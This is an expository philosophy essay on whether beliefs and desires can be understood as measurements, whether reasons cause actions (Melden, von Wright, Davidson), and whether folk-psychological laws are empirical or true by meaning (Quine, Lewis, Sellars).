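According to *Measurement-Theoretic Accounts of Propositional Attitudes* (2011), several philosophers in the late 1970s and early 1980s began to treat "believes that it's sunny outside" as a measure predicate, like "weighs two kilos". Besides Churchland, they included Hartry Field, Robert Stalnaker, Dennett and Davidson. How much the comparison explains depends on what a measurement is.

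Measurement theorists define it as a mapping that preserves structure. A carpenter can lay two rods side by side to see which is longer, or end to end to make a longer one, and she needs no numbers for either. To measure the rods, she assigns each a number φ such that

*a* is at least as long as *b* if and only if φ(*a*) ≥ φ(*b*)

φ(*a* joined to *b*) = φ(*a*) + φ(*b*)

A representation theorem states conditions on the rods under which such an assignment exists. One condition is that if *a* is at least as long as *b*, and *b* is at least as long as *c*, then *a* is at least as long as *c*. In *Measurement Theory and Engineering*, Suppes treats justifying such assignments as the first problem for any measurement procedure. A uniqueness theorem states how all the acceptable assignments are related. For length, any two differ only by a positive factor, as when the carpenter converts metres into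 feet. So if one rod is twice as long as another in one unit, it is twice as long in every unit.

Temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit is different, because the two scales disagree about where zero is as well as about the size of a degree:

*F* = 1.8*C* + 32

Ratios of temperatures differ between Celsius and Fahrenheit, but ratios of temperature differences are the same on both scales. Suppose that it was 10°C yesterday, is 20°C today and will be 40°C tomorrow. In Fahrenheit, these temperatures are 50°F, 68°F and 104°F. Today's temperature is twice yesterday's in Celsius but only 1.36 times yesterday's in Fahrenheit, so "twice as hot" is an artefact of the Celsius scale. The coming rise is twice the last one on both scales (20 degrees against 10 in Celsius, 36 against 18 in Fahrenheit), so this ratio reflects something about the weather. Ratios of temperatures are meaningful on the absolute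 scale used in the gas law, because its zero isn't arbitrary. On that scale, yesterday's air would have to reach about 293°C to be twice as hot.

### What belongs to the believer

On this account, the scale could consist of propositions instead of numbers, as Glauer (2015) explains in *The Semantic Reading of Propositionality and Its Relation to Cognitive-Representational Explanations*. The mapping would assign propositions to a person's psychological states so that logical relations among the propositions matched causal relations among the states. For example, if one belief tends to produce another, the proposition assigned to the second might follow from the one assigned to the first.

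This comparison promises to solve a puzzle about causes. Propositions are abstract and have no location, so it is hard to see how the proposition that the ice is thin could keep a hiker off a lake. Glauer answers that a state of the hiker does this, and that we use the proposition only to identify the state. In the same way, a pole fits a rack because of its length, and we use a number only to identify that length.

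The comparison also suggests a test for which features of a belief report reflect something about the believer. Green (1999) says in *Attitude ascription's affinity to measurement* that a system of ascription picks out only what it has in common with every equally good system. An English speaker may report a man's belief with "Snow is white" and a French speaker with "La neige est blanche". Both reports are correct, but the first sentence has three words and the second has four, so the number of words doesn't reflect anything about the man.

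The test helps with the dog at the gate. If nothing in the dog corresponds to the step from "The gate opens upwards" to "Something opens upwards", a measurement theorist can treat that entailment as an artefact, as a physicist treats "twice as hot" on the Celsius scale. But the physicist has a uniqueness theorem, which shows in advance which features of the scale are artefacts. Without such a theorem, the measurement theorist could dismiss anything that didn't fit the dog as an artefact.

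It is also unclear what structure propositions are supposed to measure. Stalnaker thinks they measure a structure of dispositions to act. On his view, to believe that it will rain is roughly to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it did rain and one's other beliefs were true. He takes a proposition to be a set of possible worlds, or complete ways things might be, and uses the relations among these sets to classify the dispositions. For example, the set of worlds with rain contains all the worlds with both rain and wind.

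Matthews (2007), in *The measure of mind*, gives the most developed account. He argues against the view, which Fodor did most to defend, that believing something consists in having a sentence-like representation of it in the head. He calls propositional attitudes "intentional aptitudes" and holds that propositions measure a set of psychological states with their causes and effects. Glauer contrasts this with a weaker claim he finds in Churchland and Davidson, that "believes that it will rain" describes a property of the person, not a real relation to a proposition. Someone could accept the weaker claim but doubt that anyone will ever produce a theory of measurement for beliefs.

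Davidson and Dresner both connect the measurement of belief with language. Davidson's interpreter starts from a speaker's preferences about which sentences should be true, and uses her own sentences as the scale for tracking the speaker's states. Dresner (2006), in *A measurement theoretic account of propositions*, starts from an approach to semantics modelled on the measurement of length, so he begins with the structure of a language. Chris Swoyer's work on representation in the 1980s and 1990s was more general. He studied what he called surrogative reasoning, which is reasoning about one thing to learn about another, as an engineer calculates with numbers to learn about a bridge. He thought that physical measurement captures relations among properties, such as the lengths themselves. Applied to belief, this would presumably mean relations among types of mental state, but someone would still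 have to say which relations.

### Does belief have a unit?

Crane (1990), in *An Alleged Analogy Between Numbers and Propositions*, agrees that having a temperature is not a real relation to a number, but denies that the same is true of belief. A bag of sugar weighs 2.2 pounds and also 1 kilo, and neither number is more truly its weight. Similarly, an English and a French sentence can report the same belief. But if we change the proposition, Crane argues, we change the belief, because the proposition determines what would make the belief true. Belief has no unit of measurement for us to choose. It resembles being a son, which is a real relation to one particular father, so the puzzle about causes returns.

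Joseph Melia replied that the choice of a proposition can be arbitrary too. Some philosophers identify the proposition that Ann loves Bob with an ordered list of Ann, loving and Bob. They could just as well put loving first, which would give a different abstract object. Crane (1992), in *Numbers and Propositions*, accepts the example but points out that both lists represent Ann as loving Bob. Numbers allow a similar choice, because mathematicians can define the number 3 as either of two different sets. But measuring weight also requires a choice between pounds and kilos, and belief involves no such further choice.

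Crane is right about this difference, but it may not show that belief is a real relation. If there are five people in a lift, five is the only correct number for them, and no change of unit will alter it. Measurement theorists count this as a scale with no freedom. Yet if the five people overload the lift, nobody thinks we need to explain how an abstract number helped to cause it. Similarly, a belief might have exactly one correct proposition and still be a property of the believer alone.

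Davidson would have disputed Crane's premise. According to *Measuring the Mental*, he used the analogy with measurement to extend Quine's thesis that translation is indeterminate, so that different translation manuals could fit everything a speaker says and does. An interpreter might then assign different propositions to the same state and compensate elsewhere in the scheme, much as moving a thermometer's zero changes every reading. This answers Crane only if there are rival schemes for real speakers that are equally good overall, and convincing examples are hard to find.

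### Hesperus and Phosphorus

Venus appears in the evening at some times of year and in the morning at others. The early Greeks took it for two bodies, Hesperus and Phosphorus. A Greek who did so could believe that Hesperus was shining without believing that Phosphorus was, even though Hesperus is Phosphorus. In numerical attitudes, such as weighing eight kilos, one term for a number can be replaced with another term for the same number. If a dog weighs eight kilos and there are eight planets, then the dog's weight in kilos is the number of planets, however odd that sounds.

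Churchland can reply that "Hesperus is shining" and "Phosphorus is shining" name different propositions, so swapping them is more like swapping eight for nine. Stalnaker can't give this reply if, as most philosophers think, Hesperus is Phosphorus in every possible world, because the two sentences then pick out the same set of worlds. He holds instead that someone who accepts only one of these sentences is partly ignorant of what the words stand for. This is plausible for names but less so for mathematics. Every theorem holds in all possible worlds, so on this view all theorems express the same proposition. A child who believes that 2 + 2 = 4 therefore already believes every theorem, and only has to learn which sentences express that proposition.

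In measurement terms, the Greek's case shows that the scale has to be fine enough. A thermometer marked in whole degrees can't distinguish 20.2 from 20.4, and sets of worlds can't distinguish a man who looks for Hesperus from one who looks for Phosphorus. Sentences can distinguish the two men, but they also distinguish "Ann is tall and Bob is short" from "Bob is short and Ann is tall", which seem to report one belief. Matthews's version of the uniqueness problem is the question of when two reports attribute the same attitude. A physicist would answer the corresponding question about temperature with a theorem, but there is no agreed theorem for belief.

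There is also no agreed description of the states to be measured. Matthews offers only an informal sketch of a representation theorem. Glauer, who favours the measurement account, concedes that such mappings are very easy to find, and that propositions could probably be mapped onto the movements of the sun and stars. He thinks the account will become informative only when someone has formalised both structures and specified the mapping between them.

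### Degrees of belief

Such theorems exist for degrees of belief. Marta may think rain more likely than not without being sure of it, and a forecaster might say she is 70% confident. *Computable Qualitative Probability* describes a tradition, dating back to Frank Ramsey, Bernard Koopman and Bruno de Finetti, that starts with judgements of the form "*B* is at least as likely as *A*". If the judgements satisfy certain conditions, a theorem guarantees that some assignment of probabilities agrees with all of them.

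An even simpler procedure gives Marta's confidence a number. Four tosses of a fair coin have sixteen equally likely outcomes. Suppose she thinks rain is more likely than getting one of eleven listed outcomes, but less likely than getting one of twelve. Her confidence then lies between 11/16 and 12/16, or about 0.69 and 0.75. More tosses would narrow the range, as finer marks on a ruler do. If she could keep making these comparisons however many tosses were used, only one number would be left. Real people give up long before that, so *The Measurement of Belief* explores a system that keeps an upper and a lower probability instead of a single number.

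The conditions an ordering must meet to agree with an assignment of probabilities are stricter than they look. De Finetti required, among other things, that comparisons be transitive and that adding the same separate possibility to both sides never change which is more likely. In 1959 Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg found an ordering with only five basic possibilities that met all his conditions but agreed with no assignment of probabilities. Later theorems add more conditions.

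People also violate the simplest rules of probability. In 1983 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a politically active woman called Linda to 142 students, and about 85% judged it more probable that she was a feminist bank teller than that she was a bank teller. No assignment of probabilities fits this judgment, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Some students may have taken "bank teller" to mean one who wasn't a feminist. Still, evidence could count against the claim that people have measurable degrees of belief.

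Ramsey showed how to measure desires along with beliefs from a person's choices among gambles. Suppose that Marta values staying dry with her hands free at 10, staying dry with an umbrella at 8, and getting soaked at 0. If *p* is her confidence that it will rain, leaving the umbrella is worth 10(1 − *p*) to her on average. Taking it is worth 8 whatever the weather, so she should take it if *p* is above 0.2. Doubling each value and adding 5 gives 25, 21 and 5, and the threshold is still 0.2. Her desires are therefore measured on the same kind of scale as Celsius temperatures, and saying that she wants one outcome twice as much as another is meaningless. But the numbers do determine which desire prevails, which Churchland's law about action left open.

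Degrees of confidence also raise a problem for his law about inference. Suppose that believing something means being at least 90% confident of it. A hiker is 90% confident that the ice is a foot thick, and 90% confident that either it isn't a foot thick or it will bear her weight. She can consistently be only 80% confident that it will bear her weight. She then believes that *p* and that if *p* then *q*, but not that *q*, even though she is neither confused nor distracted. Giving up the threshold would leave it unclear how the everyday word "believes" relates to the numbers.

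When we say that Marta is 70% confident that it will rain, we use both a number and a proposition. *Decision theory, propositional measurement, and unified interpretation* examines how the two are related, and treats Davidson's attempt to combine decision theory with a theory of meaning as a failure. Green argues from the contrast between decision theory and everyday psychology that if ascribing attitudes really is like measuring, the division into beliefs and desires is itself an artefact. For example, a farmer might pay a high price for a ticket that will win him money in a drought because he thinks a drought is likely, or because he would need money more in a drought. If all his choices fitted both descriptions equally well, then by Green's test the difference between them would be no more real than the difference between pounds and kilos. Most people would rather conclude that choices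 are not the only evidence of what someone believes and desires.

### Theories and other things with the same form

The force law has the same form as generalizations that posit nothing, such as the simple gas law, which also uses numbers and the relations among them. Someone who agreed with Ryle could write down laws that use propositions to classify dispositions, and deny that these laws describe anything hidden. Glauer comes to suspect that propositions measure patterns in observable behaviour, and notes that this is close to Ryle's view. Whether beliefs are more like molecules or more like the inflammability of wood depends on what the propositions measure, which the form of the laws doesn't determine.

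A generalization can have this form without being empirical. A tax rule might say that for every person *x* and every income *n*, if *x* earns *n*, then *x* owes *n*/5. The rule covers all numbers and relies on division, just as the force law does, but a man who pays nothing has not refuted it. Churchland's inference law could likewise be a rule about what people ought to conclude from what they believe. People would then mostly follow it because others taught them to.

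The parallel with physics shows that folk psychology could be stated as a theory, and it removes one objection to this, which is that talk of what beliefs are about has no place in a law. To show that folk psychology is a theory, Churchland must also show that people's behaviour could contradict its principles, as the students' answers about Linda contradicted the conditions on probability.

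## Whether reasons can cause the actions they explain

Jones says that a thought is the true cause of a hungry man's eating, so his theory works only if thoughts and desires can cause behaviour. In the years after Sellars's lectures, many philosophers influenced by Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that they cannot. In their view, giving a person's reasons makes sense of her action without identifying its cause. Sandis points out that these philosophers held very different positions, but people mainly remember them for what is now called the logical connection argument.

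### Melden's driver

In *Free Action* (1961), the philosopher A. I. Melden discusses a driver who raises his arm as he approaches a junction. Asked why, the driver says he wanted to let others know he was about to turn. Melden thought this answer describes the action more fully, as signalling. He contrasted it with explaining an explosion of petrol vapour by a spark, which does name a cause.

Melden relied on a principle he attributed to David Hume, that a cause and its effect are separate things and either could conceivably occur without the other. There can be a spark with no explosion, and anyone can describe the spark without mentioning one. Cam (1978), in *The Logical Connection Argument*, finds several versions of Melden's argument, which philosophers had often run together. The main one goes roughly as follows:

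1. If a desire causes an action, the two are distinct, and either could conceivably occur without the other.
2. If they are distinct, it must be possible to describe the desire without mentioning the action.
3. Nobody can describe a desire to raise one's arm without mentioning raising one's arm.
4. So the desire to raise one's arm does not cause the raising of it.

The third premise is the most persuasive. If we leave out what the desire is for, nothing seems to distinguish it from a desire for a cup of tea.

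### Von Wright's practical inference

The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright thought Melden was substantially right but had put the argument badly. In *Explanation and Understanding* (1971) he rebuilt it around the inference from what a person intends and believes to what he does. Suppose a man intends to ring a bell at noon and thinks he can do so only if he presses a button by then. It follows, according to von Wright, that when he thinks the time has come he will set himself to press the button, unless he forgets the time or something prevents him. Von Wright then argued, in outline:

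1. If the man's intention and belief cause his act, we must be able to establish that he has them without establishing that he acts, and establish that he acts without establishing that he has them.
2. To establish that he has the intention and belief, we must establish that he sets himself to press the button.
3. To establish that he is setting himself to press it, and that his finger isn't just twitching, we must establish that he has the intention and belief.
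4. So the intention and belief do not cause the act.

The second premise seems too strong. If the man says at eleven that he is going to ring the bell, and we have no reason to doubt him, we have good evidence of his intention even if he dies before ringing it. Cam also thinks independent evidence is available in standard cases. The first premise is doubtful too. The physicist with the cloud chamber may recognise the droplets as a trail only because she supposes a particle made them. She may have no other evidence of the particle, but it still caused the trail.

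Von Wright also assumed that a causal connection would need a general law linking that type of intention to that type of act. In *Explanation and Understanding Revisited*, Raatikainen replies that philosophers of science have mostly abandoned this requirement. On the view Raatikainen favours, one event causes another if an intervention that removed the first would have removed the second. A king who declares war because he wrongly believes his neighbour is planning an invasion would not have declared it without that belief, so the belief is a cause. This view derives from von Wright's own suggestion that a cause is something by which we could bring about or prevent its effect.

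### Davidson's reply

The most influential reply is a paper of 1963, "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", which opens Davidson's *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). It depends on distinguishing events from the words people use to describe them. Suppose that a spark caused an explosion. The spark is then the cause of the explosion, so we can replace "the spark" with "the cause of the explosion" and get:

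The cause of the explosion caused the explosion.

If a spark ignites some vapour and we call the spark "the cause of the fire", then the statement "The cause of the fire caused the fire" is trivially true. It still reports a cause, because the spark ignited the vapour whatever we call it. Since logical relations hold between descriptions and causal relations between events, a close connection between the phrases "his desire to raise his arm" and "his raising his arm" doesn't rule out a causal connection between the desire and the action.

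Davidson made a similar reply to the claim that a motive merely redescribes an action. People often describe events by their causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* gives the example of sunburn, which must be caused by exposure to the sun but is distinct from that exposure. "Signalling" could likewise describe the driver's movement partly by its cause.

Someone might still insist that a real cause must have some independent description, even if nobody uses it. Such a description is easy to supply when a man flips a switch because he wants to turn on the light, since "flipping the switch" doesn't mention the light. It is harder to supply when a man wants to raise his arm and simply raises it. Cam suggests identifying the desire by its time, for example as the one the man had at 7.34 this morning. Critics will object that this gives only the time of the desire, not its character.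 A neuroscientist might one day provide a better description, but none is available yet.

Cam also argues, more boldly, that a cause need not have an independent description. For example, nobody can say which recipe a recipe for rye bread is without mentioning rye bread, but the recipe is not a loaf, and it can help to bring one about. Similarly, we describe the desire to raise one's arm by mentioning only a kind of action. As Davidson points out, any of an indefinite number of particular acts would satisfy a desire to turn on the light, whereas the act a person performs happens at one moment and in one way. The driver could have had his desire but failed to raise his arm because his sleeve was caught in the door. So the desire and the action are distinct in the sense that Hume's principle requires, and the second premise of Melden's argument is false.

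### The reason she acted on

So far Davidson has shown only that reasons could be causes. To argue that they are, he points out that a person can have a reason for doing something and do it, but not for that reason.

Suppose Marta takes the ferry to see her brother in hospital. She also wants some fish from the market across the bay, and knows that the ferry will get her to both. Either desire would make the trip sensible, but she goes only because she wants to see her brother. Making the trip sensible therefore can't be what distinguishes her actual reason. Davidson thought the difference was that only the desire to see him caused her to go, and he saw no other good account of the word "because".

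He also noticed that people can be wrong about why they acted. A man who poisons Charles may want both to spare him pain and to get him out of the way, and he may be mistaken about which motive made him do it. If only one of them caused the poisoning, his mistake would be about which one did.

The argument's strength depends on how weak the alternatives are, and several philosophers still defend non-causal ones. Kietzmann (2022), in *Anscombe's and von Wright's non-causalist response to Davidson's challenge*, accepts Davidson's reply to Melden but thinks that two earlier philosophers could explain "because" without causes. Elizabeth Anscombe held that people know what they are doing, and why, without observing themselves. Marta's reason would then be the one she knows in this way. Self-deception is a problem for this account. In Kietzmann's example, Adrian gives money to a friend and sincerely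 believes he is doing it to help her, when his real motive is to seem generous.

To deal with such cases, Kietzmann turns to von Wright's later view that the real reason is the one that gives the best overall understanding of the action. That understanding should normally agree with the agent's own, but it should also fit his character and the rest of his life. If Adrian's friends finally persuade him that he was showing off, von Wright would say that Adrian has connected his action with his motives in a new way and has not uncovered a hidden cause. But Adrian would probably say that he had found out something that was already true when he handed over the money, and Davidson can explain this more easily.

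Hutto (1999), in *A cause for concern*, objects that calling reasons causes doesn't help us determine which reason someone acted on. That seems right. Marta's neighbour Paul would find out her reason by asking her, or by seeing whether she still goes when the market is shut. But Davidson was asking what makes it the reason she acted on, not how Paul could find it out.

Another proposal treats explaining actions by their goals as a distinct kind of explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version in which Mary eats asparagus because it is healthy, and not because it is delicious, if she would have eaten it even if it weren't delicious but not if it weren't healthy. Similarly, Marta would have gone if the market had been shut, but stayed at home if her brother had left hospital. Defenders of this view deny that such facts depend on causes. The test gives the wrong result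 if Marta has a reason in reserve. Perhaps if her brother had gone home, she would have started thinking about fish and taken the ferry anyway, but he was still the reason she went. Such cases are also a problem for anyone who defines causes by what would have happened without them, so they favour Davidson only if he can explain causation in some other way.

Fritts argues in *Reasons Explanations (of Actions) as Structural Explanations* that a reason is typically a larger activity to which the action belongs. A cook cracks eggs because she is making omelettes, and Marta is taking the ferry because she is visiting her brother. People often give their reasons like this. But suppose that Marta will also stop at the market after she crosses, because it is on her way. The crossing is then a step towards both the visit and the shopping, and it isn't obvious how its place in these activities shows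 which one she set out for.

### The climber who lets go

Even if the "because" in "he did it because he had a reason" requires a cause, a cause is not enough. Davidson imagined a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would free him of both. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused his hand to open, and they would have given him a reason to open it, but he didn't let go intentionally.

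Causal chains can also go wrong outside the body. Davidson borrowed an example from the philosopher Daniel Bennett in which a man shoots at his victim and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The gunman wanted the victim dead and caused his death, but few people would say he killed him intentionally. Philosophers call such cases deviant causal chains. Davidson concluded that a person acts intentionally only if his attitudes cause his action in the right way, and he despaired of saying what that way is.

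Later philosophers have tried to say how a reason must cause a movement for the movement to be an intentional action. Some require the movement to be sensitive to circumstances. A climber who let go on purpose would open his hand wider if the rope stuck to his glove, whereas the frightened climber's hand would open in the same way either way. Harry Frankfurt thought that what matters is whether the person guides the movement while it is going on, and that it was a mistake to look only at what happens beforehand. Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, takes this as a reason to give up causal theories and start from the idea of control. That may not get rid of causes, however, since it is hard to see how the climber could guide his hand if what he wanted and noticed had no effect on it.

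Deviant chains are a serious problem for defining intentional action as movement caused by a desire and a belief. But they are not evidence that desires cannot be causes, and in one respect they count against Melden. Suppose the climber's fear makes him want to loosen his grip, and this new desire horrifies him so much that he loses his grip. We cannot describe that desire without mentioning the loosening of his grip, yet it caused his grip to loosen. Melden could answer that this was a mere movement and not an action, since he accepted that bodily movements have causes. But he also said that actions are often identical with bodily movements, and Davidson replied that in those cases whatever causes the movement must cause the action.

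The climber example exposes a gap in Jones's theory. Jones says that thoughts lead to action but not how, so he can't distinguish a climber who lets go on purpose from one who loses his grip.

### Solubility and mass

The logical connection argument has more force against some posits than others. If "soluble" just means that a thing dissolves when put in water, then it follows logically that a soluble lump of sugar put in water will dissolve. Davidson thought that mentioning solubility was still slightly informative, but describing the structure of the crystals would explain far more. Raatikainen compares the emptier explanations by reasons to a joke in Molière, in which a doctor says that opium makes people sleepy because it has a "dormitive virtue". If a desire to raise one's arm were merely a tendency to raise it, Melden could fairly complain that mentioning the desire explains very little.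 That would be an objection to defining a mental state by a single effect, but it would not show that the state has no effects.

Mass is a better comparison for the states Jones describes. Someone who denied that mass makes things harder to accelerate would not understand the word, so mass too has a logical connection with its effects. But an engineer can measure a loaded lorry's mass on a weighbridge before it drives off, and then use that mass to explain why the lorry pulls away slowly. She identifies the mass by one of its effects and uses it to explain another.

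Paul can do the same with Marta's thought that it will rain. Jones describes this thought as the inner counterpart of the sentence "It will rain", which doesn't mention umbrellas. Paul can learn from her remark about the clouds that she has the thought, and use it to explain why she takes her umbrella. Desires are also connected to more than the actions they explain. Davidson observed that they show in feelings and in actions for which they are not the reason, and that people usually know what they want without needing evidence.

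Jones can therefore keep his claim that thoughts cause behaviour. But the principles he uses to connect them might still be impossible to refute by experience. Similarly, if "soluble" is simply defined as "dissolves when put in water", no experiment could refute the statement that soluble things dissolve in water, even though something in sugar does cause it to dissolve.

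## Whether the laws are empirical or true by meaning

One law of folk psychology is that people who want something and see a way to get it will take that way, other things being equal. If this law is true by meaning, no discovery about people can refute it, just as no census could refute the claim that bachelors are unmarried. Neuroscience would then be no threat to folk psychology, but we would learn nothing from the law about how people happen to work. If the law is empirical, we do learn something from it about how people work, but it could be false. Churchland needs it to be empirical, because he thinks folk psychology may have to be abandoned. Yet anyone who denied that people pursue what they want would seem to have misunderstood the word "want".

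### Trying to break the laws

We can test Churchland's sample laws by describing someone who seems to break one. We then ask whether we would accept that the law had failed, or insist that the person did not fear, hope or believe what we thought he did.

One of these laws is that people who fear something want it not to happen. If an engineer said he feared the old dam would burst, but didn't care whether it did and wouldn't press a button to prevent it, we would say that he expected it to burst, not that he feared it. A woman who fears that she will be offered a job abroad, and also badly wants the offer, is not a counterexample either. The law requires only that she want not to get it, and people can want incompatible things. The law looks almost as safe from counterexamples as "bachelors are unmarried".

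The law about hope does worse. Suppose a novelist hopes for years to win a certain prize, wins it, reads the letter and feels nothing. Nobody would conclude that she had never hoped to win. Churchland stated this law without an "other things being equal" clause, so as it stands it is false. Someone could reply that she must be pleased *that* she won even if she doesn't feel pleased, but that looks like a way of protecting the law from counterexamples. A psychologist could find out how often people are disappointed when they get what they hoped for by questioning them before and after.

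The law about inference seems true by meaning in some cases and empirical in others. A shopkeeper believes that today is a public holiday, and that if it is a public holiday, the bank is shut. If he heard the two statements together, agreed to both, and calmly maintained that the bank was open, we would doubt that he understood "if". But if he set off for the bank without having considered the two beliefs together, we would say that he held both and had failed to draw the conclusion.

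It is hard, though perhaps not impossible, to find a counterexample to the law about action. If a man says he wants to learn the piano, owns one and has his evenings free, but never touches it, we would look for a stronger wish, such as a wish to rest. If we found none, we would probably say that he didn't really want to learn. But a severely depressed woman may want to get up and see her children, have no contrary wish, and still stay in bed. Her doctor need not deny that she wants to see them. He could say that she isn't able to get up, but if her legs work and nothing is holding her down, he may be stretching the meaning of "able" to avoid a counterexample.

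These verdicts are only guesses about what people would say, and they don't show that any law is true by meaning. If a thermometer reads 20°C for a patient who is walking about and chatting, the nurse throws the thermometer away. She trusts the generalization about living patients' body temperature more than the reading, but that generalization is still empirical. We may likewise reject the engineer's claim to be afraid because we have so much evidence that frightened people want to avoid what they fear.

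### Quine's challenge and Churchland's use of it

Quine thought that the difference between the nurse's generalization and "bachelors are unmarried" was at most one of degree. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* he attacked the belief in a basic division between truths grounded in meaning and truths grounded in fact. Matsui explains in *Sellars, Analyticity, and a Dynamic Picture of Language* that Quine first argued that philosophers could define "analytic" only in a circle. They might call a statement analytic if it becomes a truth of logic when we replace words with synonyms. But to say when words are synonyms they need the idea of necessity, which Quine thought was no clearer than that of analytic truth.

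He then argued that experience never tests a statement alone. When a prediction fails, we must change something in our beliefs, but we can choose what. We can keep any statement if we change enough of the others, and give up any statement, even a law of logic. Paul, the neighbour who predicts Marta's ferry trip, could defend the law about action for ever by supposing that the would-be pianist secretly wishes to fail. That would not make the law true by meaning, because Paul could also have given it up.

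Morton traces the idea of folk psychology to philosophers who combined the story of Jones with Quine's treatment of all thinking as explanatory hypothesis. Quine's influence shows in Churchland's claim that folk psychology is a "corrigible" theory, one that people could correct using evidence. Churchland denies that its laws are analytic, or true by meaning, but he also holds that they give mental words their meaning. If the laws fix what "belief" means, it is hard to see how anyone could discover that beliefs break them. Churchland answers that the whole network of laws gives the word its meaning, so one law can fail while the rest keep the word in use.

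That answer doesn't cover the case Churchland cares about most, in which nearly the whole network is false. He would then say that there are no beliefs, but someone else could say that there are beliefs and that people had been wrong about almost everything about them. To rule this out, Churchland needs a premise such as "if there are beliefs, most of the laws are true of them". It isn't clear what evidence could support that premise, which looks like a claim about what the word "belief" means.

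### Lewis's detective

David Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, states such a premise openly and explains where it comes from. He starts with a detective who tells a group of listeners how X, Y and Z murdered Mr Body. X was once Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda, Y set a bomb in the attic, and so on. The listeners have never heard these names and learn their meanings only from the story. If they find out that Plum, Peacock and Mustard did these things, and that no other three people did, they must conclude that X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard.

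If no three people did anything of the kind, the names refer to nobody. They still have a meaning, just as "the moon of Venus" does, although Venus has no moon. If the detective has made one small mistake, such as putting Y in the attic at 11:17 instead of 11:37, the names still refer to the three people who nearly fit.

Lewis proposed treating everyday psychology as a story of this kind. We collect the platitudes about how mental states, sensory stimuli and bodily movements cause one another, and keep only those that everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows. A real list would be very long, but two mental terms and three platitudes are enough to show the method. Let *b* be the belief that it is raining and *d* the desire to stay dry.

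1. Rain in front of a person's open eyes tends to cause *b*.
2. Wearing good clothes tends to cause *d*.
3. In someone who is going out, *b* and *d* together, though neither alone, tend to cause the picking up of an umbrella.

Now replace the mental terms with variables, and claim that something fits. With ∃ for "there is", the result is

∃*x*∃*y* (rain before the eyes tends to cause *x* ∧ good clothes tend to cause *y* ∧ *x* and *y* together, though neither alone, tend to cause the picking up of an umbrella)

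This is the theory's Ramsey sentence, named after Frank Ramsey. It contains no mental words, so Jones's neighbours could have understood it before he taught them any. It is also empirical, because there might be no such pair of states.

What remains is a conditional: if there is such a pair of states, then *b* and *d* are such a pair. Philosophers call it the Carnap sentence. If *T* stands for the three platitudes and *R* for the Ramsey sentence, then

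*T* is equivalent to *R* ∧ (*R* → *T*)

The theory therefore splits completely into a claim about the world and a conditional that only links its words to whatever states fit the theory. According to *Rudolf Carnap's 'Theoretical Concepts in Science'*, Carnap struggled for years to say which statements of a theory are analytic before he solved the problem with Ramsey's device. Lewis amended the conditional so that the words name something only if exactly one set of states fits.

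### What could refute the toy theory

Researchers might discover an umbrella reflex, in which rain before the eyes makes anyone who is going out grab an umbrella, whatever he is wearing and whatever else is going on inside him. In that case, no pair of states would fit all three platitudes, because the state that rain produces would be enough on its own to make him grab the umbrella. The Ramsey sentence would be false, but the conditional would still be true, since it concerns only what *b* and *d* are if something fits. Everyone would know what "belief" and "desire" meant in this theory, but neither word would name anything.

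Someone can hold that platitudes fix the meanings of mental words and also that there may be no mental states. If a neuroscientist found exactly one pair of brain states that fitted the platitudes, those states would be the belief and the desire. Lewis stressed that we would deduce this identity rather than adopt it to make science simpler.

Lewis suggested replacing the full list of platitudes with the weaker claim that most of them are true. If good clothes turned out to make no difference, but a soaking the day before did, the first and third platitudes would still pick out a desire to stay dry. This matches the results of the counterexample test fairly well. One disappointed novelist doesn't show that nobody hopes, but if nothing we called hope was ever connected to what pleased people, we would wonder whether hope existed.

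The toy theory also has a defect that Lewis's full list would have to fix. Rain before a person's eyes causes a retinal image, and that image, together with the desire to stay dry, tends to lead the person to pick up an umbrella. So the image fits the role of *b* as well as the belief does. To exclude the image, we need further platitudes, such as that people can come to believe it is raining by hearing the rain with their eyes shut.

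Lewis's method also helps with the complaint that nobody cites laws when explaining what people do. If Marta took her umbrella because she believed it was raining and wanted to stay dry, then beliefs and desires exist. On Lewis's account, they exist only if something is related to behaviour in roughly the way the platitudes describe. The explanation therefore implies the laws even though it doesn't mention them.

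Unlike many readers of Sellars, Lewis said outright that no genius ever invented the theory of mental states. He counted the story of Jones as a "good myth" if our names for mental states mean what they would have meant had the story been true. He adopted the working hypothesis that the myth is good, but did not test it. His one piece of evidence was that the platitudes about mental states have a "strong odor of analyticity". A good myth would explain this, because it would make it analytic that either there are no mental states or most of the platitudes are true. This is weak evidence, since platitudes that everyone has relied on since childhood would probably seem undeniable even if they were ordinary empirical beliefs.

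The three-year-olds who misreported what they had thought was in the sweet box raise a further difficulty. They make the same mistake about other people, so they apparently don't know that people act on false beliefs, which must be one of the most important platitudes about belief. If a three-year-old already uses the word "think", either she means something different by it than adults do, or people can share a meaning without sharing all the platitudes. Lewis could reply that children are still learning the word, as they are when they call every four-legged animal a dog.

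### Laws that fix a meaning and can still go

Lewis treated "belief" as short for a description, roughly "the state that has such-and-such causes and effects". Sellars denied that theoretical predicates abbreviate descriptions like "the property which does so-and-so". He thought a theoretical word gets its meaning from the inferences people make with it, and that "red" gets part of its meaning this way too. He held that to have a concept is already to accept some laws, a view summed up in the title of his 1948 essay *Concepts as Involving Laws and Inconceivable Without Them*.

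He could say this without making the laws true by definition, because he used "analytic" in two senses. In *Is there a Synthetic a Priori?*, Sellars (1953) explained that a statement is analytic in the narrower sense if it is a truth of logic, or becomes one when we replace defined words with their definitions. "Bachelors are unmarried" is analytic in this sense. "There will be thunder after a flash of lightning" isn't, but Sellars thought it could be true by meaning in a broader sense, if speakers accept a rule that lets them infer "thunder" directly from "lightning". Such a rule has to cover hypothetical cases as well as actual ones. If all the coins in my pocket are copper, I can correctly infer that a coin from my pocket is copper, but this inference doesn't follow such a rule, because a silver coin would not have turned to copper if I had put it there.

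Matsui infers that "Copper melts at 1085°C" can now count as true by meaning, although it could not before anyone had measured the melting point. "Burning releases phlogiston" is false, but it would have counted as true by meaning among chemists who accepted the corresponding rule. On Sellars's view, what is true by meaning always depends on the rules a community accepts at a given time, and people change their rules when they find that the inferences go wrong.

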